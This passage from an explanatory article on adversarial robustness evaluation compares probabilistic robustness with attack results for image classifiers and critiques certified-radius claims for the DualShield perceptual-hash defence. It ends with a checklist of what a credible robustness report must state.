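| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
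| Random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

The ordinary network kept its correct prediction under almost 98% of small random changes, but AutoAttack made it misclassify every image. PGD training improved robustness to both random changes and attacks, while training on random noise improved only robustness to random changes.

Probabilistic robustness is measured only on images that the model classified correctly before the change. Multiplying it by accuracy on unaltered images allows a comparison across all images. At 0.03, the product is 92.6% for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the PGD-trained one, the reverse of their order on probabilistic robustness alone. At 0.12, the products are 44.6% and 79.5%. The choice between these two networks depends on how much noise the inputs will contain, even without an attacker.

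Probabilistic robustness also depends on the distribution of the noise. At 0.12, the ordinary network scored 47.1% for uniform noise but 30.6% for Gaussian noise. The benchmark also includes a stricter score, the share of correctly classified images on which at least a chosen percentage of random changes are harmless. With that percentage set at 99% and changes of up to 0.03, the ordinary network scored 89.8% and the PGD-trained one 98.0%.

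The vote share in randomized smoothing is a similar quantity, measured under Gaussian noise, and it yields a certificate for the majority vote.

### The case of perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a short code designed so that similar images get similar codes. Online platforms use these hashes to recognise re-uploads of images they have removed. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence called DualShield against people who alter an image so that it no longer matches. With DualShield, the platform slightly changes each image before publication to make later copies easier to match. When someone uploads an image, the platform compares noisy versions of it with noisy versions of the stored one and takes a majority vote.

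The certificate guarantees that an upload will still match after any change with an ℓ2 norm below about 0.3. Here the platform has the published image, so it can avoid the problem of the unknown original and certify in advance that close copies will match.

This is a very small ball for an image of 512 × 512 pixels in three colours. A change spread evenly across the image could alter each value by less than a tenth of one grey level. Rounding the values of a processed image to whole grey levels typically moves it by an ℓ2 distance of about 1, more than three times the certified radius. The attacks used ℓ2 limits of 40, 90 and 180, the smallest of which is over 130 times the certified radius.

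The average results for five of the eight protected hashes show how little the certified radius reveals about the other measurements. The mild edits include keeping 90% of each side when cropping and rotating by 2 degrees:

| Hash | Certified ℓ2 radius | White-box attack success | Mild edits that evade, before defence | Mild edits that evade, after defence | Unrelated pairs that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
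| NeuralHash | 0.2987 | 20.6% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| SSCD | 0.2993 | 3.3% | 0.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| SimDINO | 0.2993 | 43.7% | 0.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| C-PDNA | 0.2993 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 5.7% |
| C-PDQ | 0.2993 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Seven of the eight hashes have the same certified radius, 0.2993, because their votes were almost always unanimous and a unanimous vote gives the maximum radius at these settings (σ = 0.1, 5,000 votes and a failure probability of 0.001). The radius therefore can't be used to rank these hashes. SSCD and SimDINO have the same radius, yet the attack succeeded more than ten times as often against SimDINO.

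C-PDQ has the maximum radius and no successful attacks, but it is as useless as the classifier that gives every input the same class, because it matched every pair of unrelated images in the test. Sun and colleagues report that it behaved this way before they added their defence. Including C-PDQ also improves the defence's averages, such as white-box attack success, which is 11.8% across all eight hashes and 13.5% without it.

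Averaged over the eight hashes, the white-box attack succeeded on 0.09% of images at a limit of 40, 4.6% at 90 and 30.8% at 180. These results fall far outside the certified ball, so no proof supports them, and a stronger attack might succeed more often. Sun and colleagues call the attack adaptive, but their description doesn't mention averaging gradients over the noisy comparisons, a standard step against a randomised defence.

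Mild edits may be enough to evade the match without an attack. The defence raised the average evasion rate for these edits from about 0.3% to 6%. For SSCD, the rate reached almost 24%, mainly because of cropping and rotation. The defence therefore made these hashes harder to evade with an optimised pixel attack, but made most of them easier to evade with mild edits. The certificate covers neither the large pixel attacks nor the edits.

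### What a credible report must state

- **The perturbation set.** Give the norm, radius, pixel scale and image size for both the proof and the attack. If the sets differ, say so, as *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* does when it warns that its ℓ2 certificate is not a full certificate against its ℓ∞ attacker.
- **The counts.** Give the number of test images, how the evaluators chose them, and how many the model got wrong, the verifier proved, the attack broke and neither decided. Use the same denominator throughout.
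- **The proof.** Name the verifier and its time limit, and state what arithmetic the proof assumes. For smoothing, add the noise level, number of votes and failure probability.
- **The attack.** Describe what the attacker knows, the number of steps, restarts and queries, and how the evaluators adapted the attack to the defence.
- **The altered images.** For flexible attacks, state the similarity limit and how often people still gave the original label.
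- **Ordinary performance.** Report accuracy on unaltered inputs or, for a matching system, how often unrelated items match.
- **Behaviour in use.** State the largest change the system is meant to withstand, what enforces that limit, and what happens when a certificate fails.
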